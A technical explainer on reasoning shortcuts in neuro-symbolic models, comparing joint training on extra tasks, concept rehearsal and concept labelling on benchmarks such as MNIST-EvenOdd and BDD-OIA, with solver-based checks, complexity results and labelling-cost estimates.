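The scores for the sum alone are harder to interpret. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks got label scores of only about 68 and 67, so their training had not reached an optimum, which partly explains their misread digits. The Semantic Loss reached 99.5, but its labels come from a separate neural layer, so they can be correct even when the reported digits don't add up to them.

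When a product is 0, a network can misread a digit and still give the right label, even if the data contain all pairs of digits. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on sums and products separately, with ten runs for each. The networks gave wrong digits but the right label 94 times, always on multiplication problems whose product was 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all these errors occurred with 7 instead.

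The 94 errors that Xu calls shortcuts are scattered mistakes on individual images, and no consistent wrong grounding fits all the products. There were 9.4 per network, more than the 6.2 expected if the errors on the two images were independent. A sum label would expose most of them. For example, reading a 0 and a 7 as a 0 and a 1 leaves the product at 0 but changes the sum from 7 to 1. Xu didn't train on both tasks together, so it isn't known whether this would reduce the errors.

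### Beyond three pairs of digits

MNIST-AddMul is a small test. Six of the ten digits never occur, and the test images contain the same three pairs as the training images. Marconato and colleagues also tried only one combination of tasks, which leaves a single grounding. A check of the theory should also include a second task that the theory predicts will not help. He and Li's experiment with remainders, described earlier, provides this comparison, but it too used handwritten digits and arithmetic.

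The August revision of the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues lists joint training as tested only on MNIST arithmetic. Its table has question marks for Kandinsky (images of simple shapes), CLEVR (rendered objects) and BDD-OIA (driving scenes). A question mark doesn't prove that no test exists, since the table also has one for per-item extractors on digit sums, although the 2023 paper tested them and found no shortcuts.

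Researchers have tested other remedies on harder images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested their prototype method on rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts. With one labeled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with images of simple shapes. The experiment did not test joint training, but the same benchmark could be used to do so.

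Training on the BDD-OIA dataset is much like joint training on several tasks, although Marconato and colleagues didn't use it for that purpose. Each dashcam image has four labels, for whether the car can move forward, must stop, can turn left and can turn right. One network predicts 21 concepts, and the rules derive all four labels from them. With DeepProbLog and no concept labels, the F1 score was 71.4 for the four labels but only 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the score for the four labels to 68.2.

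Training on one of the four labels does little to correct the concepts behind the others, because the labels depend on mostly different concepts. The rule for turning left uses six concepts, the rule for turning right uses six others, and the remaining nine determine whether to go forward or stop. Training on labels for turning left therefore can't correct an extractor that misreads pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues calculate that the number of groundings that fit the labels has 904 digits. Their count assumes perfect labels and complete data, so it is only a rough guide to what happens on real roads.

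### When training misses the only grounding left

Having only one grounding that fits the tasks doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Takemura and Inoue started with MNIST-Half, whose four sums allow three groundings under ordinary addition, and added more sums and rules for them. Adding 0 + 2 requires the network to classify 2 correctly, which leaves only the intended grounding.

Each system trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and digit accuracy is averaged over ten runs. NeurASP, which combines a neural network with a logic solver, appears twice in the table, once with a list of the valid digit pairs and once with a general rule for addition.

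| System | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, general rule | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the images of 0 to 4 in the standard MNIST test set show a 0 or a 1. Both shortcuts for the original sums read these two digits correctly and the other three incorrectly, so either would produce the accuracy of about 41% that recurs in the results. Neither shortcut fits the data once 0 + 2 is included, but NeurASP with the general rule still scored 41.1%. It seems to have stayed close to a shortcut that was no longer optimal.

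The lower scores probably have other causes. A network that outputs 0 for every image would score 19.1%, but always outputting 0 isn't a reasoning shortcut because it gets most of the sums wrong. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below what guessing would score and is the same in all the settings, which suggests a fault in the setup. Developers still need to check what the network has learned, even when their set of tasks leaves only one grounding.

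### Tasks that arrive one after another

Joint training also requires the labels of all tasks to stay in use. If the engineers train the network first on the car's labels and then only on the ambulance's, the second stage allows 2² × 2² = 16 groundings, of which only four also fit the car's rule. The network could then start reading a lone red light as an empty road, which would not change what the ambulance does but would send the car through the light. This loss of earlier abilities during later training is called catastrophic forgetting.

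*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo et al., 2023) studied this problem on three benchmarks. The tasks within each benchmark share the same rules and differ only in their data, so the experiments don't test what happens when a task adds a new rule.

The first benchmark, MNAdd-Seq, divides digit addition into nine tasks. The first task contains pairs of digits that sum to 0 or 1, the next pairs that sum to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. Only the intended grounding fits all nine tasks. But the last task contains only the digits 7, 8 and 9, so by itself it doesn't constrain how the network classifies the other seven. When DeepProbLog trained on the tasks in order, without concept labels or any protection against forgetting, its final concept accuracy across all nine was 6.7%. Training on all the data at once gave about 99%.

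A common protection is replay, which stores some earlier examples and mixes them into later training, so the earlier constraints still apply, at least to the stored examples. Dark Experience Replay, which also stores the old network's outputs, raised concept accuracy to 81.3% with 1,000 stored examples.

Replay can't remove a shortcut that fits every task. The second benchmark, MNAdd-Shortcut, has two tasks. The first contains only the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and the second contains all pairs of odd digits. If the network maps 4 to a, it must map 6 to 10 − a, 8 to 12 − a, 0 to a − 4 and 2 to a − 2 to get the sums right. All of these are digits when a is between 4 and 9, so six groundings fit the first task. The second task determines the odd digits but contains no even ones, so all six groundings would still fit under joint training.

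The networks often learned the shortcut with a = 9, probably because a handwritten 4 can look like a 9. This shortcut maps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. Marconato and colleagues found it even when they trained the networks on both tasks at once.

Labeling some concepts during each task didn't solve the problem. With concept labels for 10% of the examples, Dark Experience Replay ended with 49.5% concept accuracy, about what a network would get by reading the odd digits correctly and the even ones incorrectly. According to Marconato and colleagues, the network learns good concepts for one task, but training on the next task corrupts them. The stored sums don't prevent this, because the shortcut gives the same sums.

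In the third benchmark, CLE4EVR, the network sees two objects and must predict whether they have the same color, the same shape, both or neither. Each of its five tasks introduces two new colors and two new shapes, from ten of each. To handle the colors in a task, the network only has to assign the two colors different values, which it can do in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. The five tasks have no colors in common, so 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, color assignments are consistent with all of them. Without concept labels, the best replay method kept label accuracy at 85.5%, but its concept accuracy was 11.1%, close to what guessing among ten values would give.

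More tasks of this kind wouldn't identify the colors. Even if the data contained every pair of colors, the network could rename all ten without affecting whether two objects match.

### Rehearsing concepts as well as labels

To preserve the concepts, Marconato and colleagues proposed a method called COOL. It adds concept labels for a few examples in each task, and with each replayed example it stores the concept probabilities that the network gave before the new task. Training then adds the following penalty, averaged over the replayed examples:

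**a × KL(current concept probabilities ‖ stored ones) − b × log p(y | x; K),**

where a and b are weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The second term is ordinary replay of the labels.

The table compares COOL with Dark Experience Replay for different shares of examples with concept labels. The first number is concept accuracy across all tasks, and the second is label accuracy on new combinations of familiar digits or objects, such as an odd digit with an even one.

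| Benchmark | Concept labels | Dark Experience Replay | COOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 0% | 19.6 / 7.9 | 24.1 / 4.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 1% | 49.3 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 53.2 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 10% | 49.5 / 6.8 | 80.2 / 57.1 |
| CLE4EVR | 0% | 7.7 / 27.5 | 8.5 / 25.6 |
| CLE4EVR | 1% | 19.1 / 24.9 | 85.9 / 91.1 |
| CLE4EVR | 10% | 19.2 / 26.1 | 87.9 / 91.9 |

Without concept labels, COOL made little difference on these two benchmarks, because it preserves whatever the network has learned, including shortcuts. The difference in concept accuracy on MNAdd-Shortcut is well within the variation between runs. When 1% of the examples had concept labels (about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects), COOL did much better than replay alone.

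Label accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing a method. On MNAdd-Shortcut with 10% concept labels, COOL read far more digits correctly than Dark Experience Replay but scored lower on the labels of the two training tasks (70.7% versus 77.5%).

On MNAdd-Seq, where no shortcut fits all the tasks, COOL helped even without concept labels. Its concept accuracy was 84.5%, only slightly above Dark Experience Replay's 81.3%. The benefit was larger on the next task, which the network had not yet trained on. There, COOL's label accuracy averaged 83.2 percentage points above an untrained network's, compared with 44.5 points for Dark Experience Replay.

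Marconato and colleagues justify concept rehearsal with a bound on the average label loss after t tasks. It is at most

**(1/t) × loss on the current task + ((t − 1)/t) × (old network's loss on earlier tasks + γ × total change in concept probabilities on their examples).**

So if the old network did well on the earlier tasks and the concept probabilities have hardly changed, the new network will also do well on those tasks. The constant γ can become large if either network gives a correct label a very low probability. The bound also adds up changes over all earlier examples, whereas COOL can check only the stored ones.

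The bound concerns label loss, so it also holds for a network that has learned a shortcut. This could be a problem when a later task has a different rule. Suppose the network has learned from the car's labels to report pedestrians as red lights. Training on the ambulance's labels would tend to correct this, but the rehearsal penalty would favour the old concepts. The engineers would need to check the concepts, or label a few, before rehearsing them.

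## How can a set of tasks be checked and chosen before training?

Whether a shortcut exists depends on the rules, the concept combinations in the data and the kind of extractor, but not on the images. Before training, developers can therefore use a general-purpose solver to check whether any grounding other than the intended one gives the correct labels for every task. If one does, they can also work out which extra task would remove it.

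The list of concept combinations that occur in the data is the hardest input to supply, because developers who train on labels usually don't know the concepts behind each example. They can annotate a small sample or use a simulator that records the concepts it draws. A sample may be enough for a per-item extractor. If the sample includes every concept value and only the intended grounding fits it, then only the intended grounding fits the full data, because each further combination adds a constraint on how the extractor reads those same values. A shortcut that fits the sample may still fail on the full data. For an unrestricted extractor, ruling out shortcuts on a sample is weaker evidence, because the network can misread any combination that the sample lacks.

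### Searching for a second grounding

Takemura and colleagues write the search as an answer-set program, which is a list of logical rules whose solutions a solver can enumerate. It works as follows:

1. Confirm that the intended grounding satisfies every rule.
2. Let each network output take any concept value. Optionally, require a different value for each output.
3. Forbid every assignment that breaks a rule. For example, if the first and last outputs must sum to 3, forbid all assignments in which they don't.
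4. Forbid the intended grounding as well, and search for a solution.

If the solver finds nothing, the intended grounding is the only one that fits. To check several tasks together, developers add every task's forbidden assignments in step 3 and run the program once.

Takemura and colleagues ran the program on eight benchmarks and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions. The table gives the number of shortcuts when the network may merge concept values and when it may not.

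| Benchmark | Network outputs | Merging allowed | One-to-one only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

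Every search took less than 0.6 seconds, though the last four benchmarks used only the few hand-written examples described earlier. An entry of "at least 10,000" means only that the solver reached the limit. The true number could be 10,001 or many billions, so developers can't use these entries to tell which benchmark is worse or whether an extra task has helped. If they only need to know whether any shortcut exists, they can stop the search at the first solution.

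Unless something in the training prevents merging, developers should run the check with merging allowed. Otherwise MNIST-Math, like MNIST-Half, would look free of shortcuts.

### Counting with countrss

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rsbench collection and a counting tool called countrss. The tool represents a grounding as a matrix of zeros and ones. For a single digit, the matrix has ten columns for the true values and ten rows for the values the network outputs. Each column contains exactly one 1, in the row of the value the network outputs for that digit. If two columns have their 1 in the same row, the network merges those two digits.

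The tool then writes a logical formula that is true only if the matrix leads to the right label for every concept combination in the data. With several tasks, the formula requires the right label for each task. A model counter, a program that counts the ways to make a formula true, then finds how many matrices qualify. For larger problems, an approximate counter estimates the number. The tool covers every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, which doesn't meet the tool's technical assumptions.

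Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate countrss on two tasks with three bits. The first is to compute the bits' parity, and the second is to decide whether all three are 1 (AND). On complete data, they report 24 shortcuts for parity and 6 for AND. A calculation by hand gives the same numbers if each network output is a function of exactly one ground-truth bit and no two outputs use the same bit. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair outputs with bits, and each output can copy its bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 groundings to test.

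Parity allows any of the six pairings, with either no bits or two bits flipped, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 groundings. AND allows the six pairings but no flips, which gives 6. Both totals include the intended grounding, so parity has 23 shortcuts and AND has 5.

A single training example leaves 192 of the 384 groundings under parity. Under AND, it leaves 48 if the label is "yes" and 336 if it is "no", because "yes" requires all three outputs to be 1 and "no" rules out only that case.

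These counts depend heavily on the assumptions about the extractor. The table compares four kinds of extractor on complete data and includes joint training on both tasks.

| Extractor | Parity | AND | Both tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network reads each bit in turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate network for each bit | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| As countrss assumes here | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Unrestricted | 65,536 | 823,543 | 6,912 |

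Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that parity is more ambiguous than AND. For an unrestricted extractor, however, AND is more ambiguous, because seven of the eight combinations share the label "no". A check is therefore useful only if its assumptions match the network that developers will train.

For an unrestricted extractor on complete data, the closed formula gives the count without a solver. The version in the appendix to Bortolotti and colleagues' paper includes the factor M^M once for every combination instead of once for every label, which makes the result far too large.

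### When the check is clean but training fails

In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained one digit network on two tasks at once. Each input had eight digits. One label indicated whether the first two digits had the same sum as the next two, and the other indicated whether the fifth and sixth had the same product as the last two. According to the paper, a network could solve both tasks by reading every digit as 4. But that reading always makes both equations true, so it fits only if the training data contain no false equations.

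If all combinations of digits occur, only the intended grounding fits both equations. The equation with sums forces evenly spaced digits to stay evenly spaced, so only two groundings fit it, the intended one and the one that replaces each digit d with 9 − d. The equation with products rules out the second because 0 × 1 equals 0 × 2, but 9 × 8 doesn't equal 9 × 7.

In this experiment, DeepProbLog reached 80% label accuracy but 11% digit accuracy, about the same as guessing. It had only 1,000 training examples and was still far from the optimum.

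### MNIST-EvenOdd by hand

MNIST-EvenOdd is small enough to check without a solver. Its training data contain eight sums, four with even digits and four with odd digits:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

The even sums are the same as in the first task of MNAdd-Shortcut. If the network reads 4 as a, the other even digits follow, and a can be any digit from 4 to 9. The odd digits work the same way. If the network reads 9 as b, then

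**α(1) = 10 − b, α(3) = 12 − b, α(5) = b − 4 and α(7) = b − 2.**

All of these are digits when b is between 4 and 9, so b also has six possible values. No sum mixes even and odd digits, so a and b can be chosen independently, and 6 × 6 = 36 groundings fit. The intended one has a = 4 and b = 9.

The other 35 match the number Takemura and colleagues found. Marconato and colleagues give 7 × 7 in their appendix. That would be right if the network could also output 10, because a = 10 and b = 10 satisfy all the equations, but its highest output is 9.

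The calculation also explains the single one-to-one shortcut in the table of results. This shortcut has a = 9 and b = 4, and it swaps each digit with the one five away: 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9.

If a is wrong, the network misreads all five even digits, and if b is wrong, it misreads all five odd ones. Both are wrong in 25 of the 36 groundings, so in those the network gets every digit wrong. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this benchmark, its F1 score was 0.94 for the labels and 0.06 for the concepts.

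### Adding products to the sums

Suppose the developers can also obtain the product for some of these pairs. The sum and the product together determine two digits up to their order, so the only question is whether the network can still swap them. The table shows which shortcuts remain when one pair has a product label.

| Pair with a product label | Product | Values that still fit | Groundings left |
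| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | a = 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 16 | a = 4 | 6 |
| 4 and 6 | 24 | a = 4 or 6 | 12 |
| 4 and 8 | 32 | a = 4 or 8 | 12 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 | b = 9 or 5 | 12 |
| 3 and 7 | 21 | b = 9 or 5 | 12 |
| 1 and 9 | 9 | b = 9 | 6 |
| 3 and 9 | 27 | b = 9 | 6 |

The product for 0 and 6 determines all the even digits, because reversing those two would force the network to read 4 as 10, which it can't do. The network can reverse 4 and 6 if it also reads 0 as 2, 2 as 4 and 8 as 6.

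Two product labels are enough if one is for the pair (0, 6) or (2, 8) and the other is for (1, 9) or (3, 9). Labeling (1, 5) and (3, 7) is a poor choice because b = 5 reverses both pairs and fits both products. A product label for only one of the eight pairs is never enough, since it leaves all six options for the digits in the other half.

A single new pair can be enough, however, if it combines an even digit with an odd one. For a 0 and a 1 with the sum 1, the readings must satisfy (a − 4) + (10 − b) = 1, so b must be 5 more than a. Only a = 4 and b = 9 satisfy this, so the developers don't need any products. A 4 and a 9 with the sum 13 would help much less, because six groundings satisfy the resulting condition, a + b = 13. Of the 25 pairs of an even and an odd digit, 12 leave only the intended grounding and 13 leave six.

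### He and Li's learnability test

He and Li use their constraint problem as a similar check. A solver lists the problem's solutions. If there is exactly one, the task is learnable, meaning that enough labeled examples can bring the concept error as close to zero as desired.

For learnable tasks, they also give a number of examples N that keeps the expected concept error below ε:

**N > (1/κ) × ln(|B|/ε),**

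where |B| is the number of possible concept combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest. For digit sums with all 100 pairs equally common and a target error of 1%, this is about 920 examples. If the rarest pair occurs only once in 10,000 examples, it is about 92,000. The estimate is cautious, because the proof waits until every combination has appeared, and a few combinations are often enough to determine all the concepts.

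He and Li assume that the extractor already separates the concept values into distinct groups and only has to learn which group is which. They pretrained their networks to separate the values this way. The test therefore doesn't cover merging and would classify MNIST-Half as learnable despite its two merging shortcuts.

Besides the solutions, the program reports the disagreement d, the number of concept values that remain in doubt. He and Li found that fewer solutions don't always mean less disagreement. Remainders of digit sums illustrate why. The remainder after division by 9 leaves two groundings, the intended one and one that swaps 0 and 9, so only two digits are in doubt. Division by 10 also leaves two groundings, but the wrong one shifts every digit by five, so all ten are in doubt.

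Combined tasks become learnable if their constraints together have exactly one solution, according to a result by He and Li. For two remainder tasks, this condition is easy to check without a solver. The remainders by m and by n together determine the remainder by their least common multiple, and only the intended grounding fits if that multiple is greater than 10. Of the 36 pairs of divisors from 2 to 10, 26 meet this condition. The pair 2 and 5 fails because its least common multiple is 10, so the shift by five still satisfies both tasks.

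Developers could in principle solve each task once and then compare the lists of solutions for any combination of tasks, but weak tasks have very long lists. The remainder-by-2 task alone has 28,800 one-to-one solutions, and about 19.5 million if the network may merge digits. Solving the combined constraints directly avoids building these lists. He and Li leave how to choose tasks to future work.

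### Why the general problem is hard

The solver was fast on the benchmarks, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether only the intended grounding fits is coNP-complete, and therefore hard in the worst case. One example is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, and anyone can quickly check it against the rules. To prove that none exists, a solver may have to rule out an enormous number of candidates, and no known method always avoids this.

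The proof turns any logical formula into a grounding problem. Each variable has a pair of network outputs, which can be in the intended order or swapped, so each grounding represents a true-or-false setting of all the variables. The rules always allow the intended grounding, which represents "all true", and allow any other grounding only if its setting satisfies the formula. The intended grounding is therefore the only one allowed if and only if no setting satisfies the formula, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

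Setting every variable to true might satisfy the formula, but that setting would correspond to the intended grounding, not to a shortcut. The proof therefore adds one more variable and requires it to be false, so that no satisfying setting has every variable true.

The same construction gives one shortcut for each setting of the variables that satisfies the formula. Counting shortcuts is therefore as hard as counting those settings, which is #P-complete and usually much harder than finding one. This is a reason to search for a second grounding instead of counting shortcuts when the exact number doesn't matter.

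Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard because it has as a special case the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. In the proof, each element becomes a network output, and each set becomes a rule that fixes its outputs to their correct values. There are no other rules, so the intended grounding is the only one that fits if and only if the chosen sets cover every output. The argument also works for choosing tasks if each set becomes a task whose label lists the values of the concepts in that set.

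### Choosing tasks by the shortcuts they remove

Developers can also use set cover to choose tasks. They list the shortcuts that fit their existing tasks and note which of them each candidate task would exclude. They then look for candidates that together exclude every shortcut on the list. A simple greedy method is to add the task that excludes the most remaining shortcuts and repeat until none are left.

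Suppose the candidates in MNIST-EvenOdd are the eight product labels. The greedy method starts with one of the four labels that reduce 36 groundings to 6, such as the product of 0 and 6. It then chooses the product of 1 and 9 or of 3 and 9, which leaves only the intended grounding. If the sum of a 0 and a 1 were also a candidate, the method would choose it first and stop.

The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set of tasks. Suppose six shortcuts remain, numbered 1 to 6. Task A excludes 1, 2 and 3, task B excludes 4, 5 and 6, and task C excludes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method chooses C first because it excludes the most shortcuts, but then it needs both A and B to exclude 3 and 6, even though A and B alone would have been enough. By a standard result on set cover, the greedy method needs at most about 1 + ln k times as many tasks as the smallest set, where k is the number of shortcuts.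 For 35 shortcuts, this factor is about 4.6.

When there are too many shortcuts to list, developers can adapt the repair loop of Takemura and colleagues and add tasks instead of pins:

1. Check all the candidate tasks together with the existing ones. If a shortcut still fits, no selection from the candidates will be enough.
2. Otherwise, start with the existing tasks and search for one shortcut.
3. Add a candidate task that the shortcut gets wrong.
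4. Search again, and stop when there are no shortcuts left.

The loop needs at most one round per candidate task and requires no counting. Step 1 can save a lot of work because it reveals, before anyone collects labels, any symmetries that all the candidate tasks share.

If developers can use only some of the tasks they need, the number of remaining shortcuts can be a misleading guide to which tasks to choose. Suppose they already have the remainder by 2 and can add either the remainder by 3 or the remainder by 5. Adding 3 leaves 16 one-to-one groundings and adding 5 leaves only 2, so the greedy method would add 5. But adding 5 leaves all ten digits in doubt, while adding 3 leaves eight. If training picked one of the remaining groundings at random, the extractor would misread an average of 50% of the digits after adding 5 and 40% after adding 3.

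### A minimum number of labels

For an unrestricted extractor, developers can rule out some sets of tasks without a solver. Each concept combination in the data needs its own list of task labels, so the tasks together must allow at least as many different lists as there are combinations in the data. Tasks that meet this minimum may still give two combinations the same list.

BDD-OIA is far from meeting this minimum. Its four yes-or-no labels have 16 combinations, or 12 once the rules exclude moving forward and stopping at the same time. Its 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations (2²¹). Many of these never occur on real roads, but even 13 in the data would be too many for 12 label combinations. If the 16,082 training images contained 1,000 different concept combinations, developers would need at least seven more yes-or-no tasks, since six would give at most 12 × 2⁶ = 768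 label combinations. Seven would be enough only if each new task split the existing groups almost evenly, which real driving decisions are unlikely to do.

The minimum doesn't apply to extractors that process each item separately. For these, the 19 possible sums of two digits are enough to separate all 100 digit pairs. Developers could therefore need fewer extra tasks if the extractor processes street scenes one object at a time.

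## What does an extra task cost compared with labelling concepts?

Labeling all 16,082 BDD-OIA training images for seven extra yes-or-no tasks would take 112,574 labels, while labeling them for all 21 concepts would take 337,722. The tasks would cost a third as much if seven suitable ones exist, seven are enough to remove the shortcuts, and every label costs the same. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues describes both remedies as potentially very effective but expensive. Which one is cheaper depends mostly on where the labels come from.

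### Labels that already exist

An annotator who labels a pair of handwritten digits with their product must read both digits first. Writing down the digits themselves would be less work and would give the network more information. The same applies to any task label that a person works out from the concepts, so an extra task saves annotation only if its label comes from another source.

The labels for an extra task often already exist. In the shopping example, the till had already recorded the price of every basket. A vehicle's log records when the driver stopped, and nobody has to label the concept that made the driver stop.

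To use these labels, developers still have to match each log entry with the right video frame. If the log and video clocks differ by two seconds, the frame in which a pedestrian steps out may get the label "go", and a wrong label can exclude the intended grounding. The log must also contain everything the rule depends on. For example, an ambulance drives through red lights only in an emergency, so its log is misleading unless it shows when the siren was on.

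Some records contain the concept itself. If a traffic light's controller logs when the light was red, developers can get labels for that concept without manual labelling and don't need a second task for it.

### Rules and suitable tasks

Each new task needs a correct rule as well as labels. The rule for products is simply multiplication, but writing a rule for ambulances requires someone who knows how ambulance drivers behave, including the exceptions. Because the tasks share one extractor, a mistake in one rule can corrupt the concepts that all of them use. Labelling concepts requires no such rule, although annotators have to agree on definitions, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

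It may also not be obvious how to construct a natural task that removes every shortcut, as the survey notes. In Sudoku, for example, whether a 4 × 4 board is valid doesn't depend on which digit is which, so all 4! = 24 ways of renaming the digits give the right labels. Predicting the sum of the top left four cells as a second task wouldn't help, because on a valid board it is always 10. The sum of two neighboring cells would help, but people who collect Sudoku boards have no reason to record it.

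If no natural task separates two concepts, confusing them may do little practical harm, except to people who rely on the model's explanations. Marconato and colleagues point out that some shortcuts matter more than others. For example, mistaking a red light for a pedestrian is often worse than mistaking it for a stop sign. They list accounting for these differences as an open problem.

### Computing with several sets of rules

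Extra tasks also make training slower, because DeepProbLog has to compute a probability for every label of every example. Developers can either evaluate each knowledge base separately and add the losses, or join the knowledge bases into one and compute the joint probability of all the labels.

Both methods have the same optima, but their losses can differ a lot elsewhere. Suppose the images show a 2 and a 6, so the sum is 8 and the product is 12. The network gives probability 1 to the first digit being a 3, and probability one half each to the second being a 4 or a 5. The sum is right if the second digit is 5, and the product is right if it is 4. Each label therefore has probability one half, and the separate losses add up to 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. But neither reading gives both labels, so their joint probability is 0 and the combined loss is infinite.

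In BDD-OIA, the rules use separate groups of six, six and nine concepts, which reduces computation. Listing the concept combinations for each group separately takes 2⁶ + 2⁶ + 2⁹ = 640 steps per image, compared with 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, for all 21 concepts together.

Developers can avoid such lists by compiling the rules once into a circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that yields the probability of a label. Because the three groups in BDD-OIA don't overlap, a good compiler would keep the circuit small. If the tasks use the same concepts in different ways, a combined circuit can be much larger than the separate ones. For some common types of circuit, its size can approach the product of their sizes in the worst case. Three circuits with 1,000 operations each take 3,000 operations to evaluate separately, but a combined circuit could take up to a billion. The combined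 circuit can also be smaller than the separate ones if the rules together exclude most combinations of concept values.

Separate evaluation therefore seems the safer default, and it also works for examples missing some of the labels. With either method, the extra computation ends with training, since the finished car needs only the extractor and its own rule.

### How many concept labels are enough?

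Takemura and colleagues calculate how many concept labels it takes to identify the intended grounding among those that fit the rules. They assume one-to-one groundings. Each query asks for the correct value of one network output, and the developers may choose it after seeing the earlier answers. If there are k shortcuts and r concept values, the number of queries needed to be sure of success is

**at least log_r(k + 1), rounded up, and at most |Δ|,**

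where |Δ| is the number of outputs on which the fitting groundings disagree. The lower bound holds because each answer has at most r possible values, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q groundings. The upper bound holds because only the intended grounding agrees with the correct answers for all the disputed outputs.

Their example is the one with four outputs, in which the outer two and the inner two must each sum to 3. Eight groundings fit:

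| First output | Groundings that fit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 (intended) and 0, 2, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 3, 2 and 1, 3, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 3, 1 and 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 2, 0 and 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Here k = 7 and r = 4, and log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two queries are needed. All four outputs are in dispute, so the upper bound is 4. The developers first ask about the first output. The answer, 0, leaves the two groundings in the top row. They then ask about the second output, and the answer, 1, leaves only the intended grounding.

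Using the second query on the last output would have ruled out neither of the remaining groundings, because both give it the value 3. Takemura and colleagues suggest always asking about the output to which the remaining groundings give the largest number of different values. This takes at most |Δ| or k queries, whichever is smaller, but it requires a list of all the groundings that fit, which can be very long.

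For the 36 groundings of MNIST-EvenOdd, which include ones that merge digits, the same formulas give a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 10. Two concept labels are enough, one for any even digit and one for any odd digit, which equals the number of product labels needed in the earlier example. The bounds can be too far apart to be useful. For BDD-OIA, the count of at least 10,000 shortcuts implies only that at least four queries are needed, while greedy repair used 21 pins.

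Like a pin, each answer in this analysis counts for every image of a concept, not just for the one that an annotator labels.

### Which kind of label tells the network more?

One task label can rule out more unintended groundings than one concept label. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labeling a single digit always leaves six groundings, because it determines only the even digits or only the odd ones. Labeling the sum of a 0 and a 1 constrains both sets and leaves only the intended grounding. Task labels are less dependable, though, since labeling the sum of a 4 and a 9 also leaves six.

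A task label is most informative when it connects concepts that the other rules leave unconnected, or when few combinations of concept values produce it. The car's rule alone allows an unrestricted extractor 27 groundings. Labeling all the concepts in any one of the three "stop" scenes reduces this to 9. Adding the ambulance's label for the lone red light also leaves 9, because no other scene is labeled "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance. Adding it for the lone pedestrian instead leaves 18, because the extractor can still predict a red light that isn't there.

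The amount of information in a label is a poor guide to its value. The sum of two random digits carries about 4.0 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a label on one digit and 6.6 bits for labels on both. But the sum stays the same if the network swaps the two digits, so it can't be used to detect that error.

Concept labels are also easier to reuse. With all the concept labels and the rules, developers can compute the labels for any task, including one they think of years later. They can recover concepts from task labels only if each combination of concepts gives a different set of task labels.

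### The case for each

When people can recognise the concepts at a glance, a few labels can greatly improve concept accuracy. With one labelled image per digit, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4% to 96%. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* also uses one labelled image per concept, along with altered copies of it. Its method reached a digit accuracy of 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards, compared with 27% and 32% for an earlier method without prototypes. A person can label ten digits in a minute, so collecting product labels just to identify digits would be hard to justify.

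Concept labels are less effective with an unrestricted extractor. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case, developers have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and still misread the others. Suppose annotators label both digits in 98 of the 100 possible pairs but leave out 3 with 5 and 5 with 3. A network trained on sums could still swap the digits in those two pairs. Extra tasks have the same weakness. A comparison task would catch the error, because the first digit is smaller in one pair and larger in the other, but only if those pairs had comparison labels. A log may supply task labels for every combination at no extra cost, though, whereas annotators charge for each image.

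Foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) could supply concept labels cheaply, but the labels could be quite noisy. The survey cites studies from 2025 in which such models misidentified even basic visual concepts.

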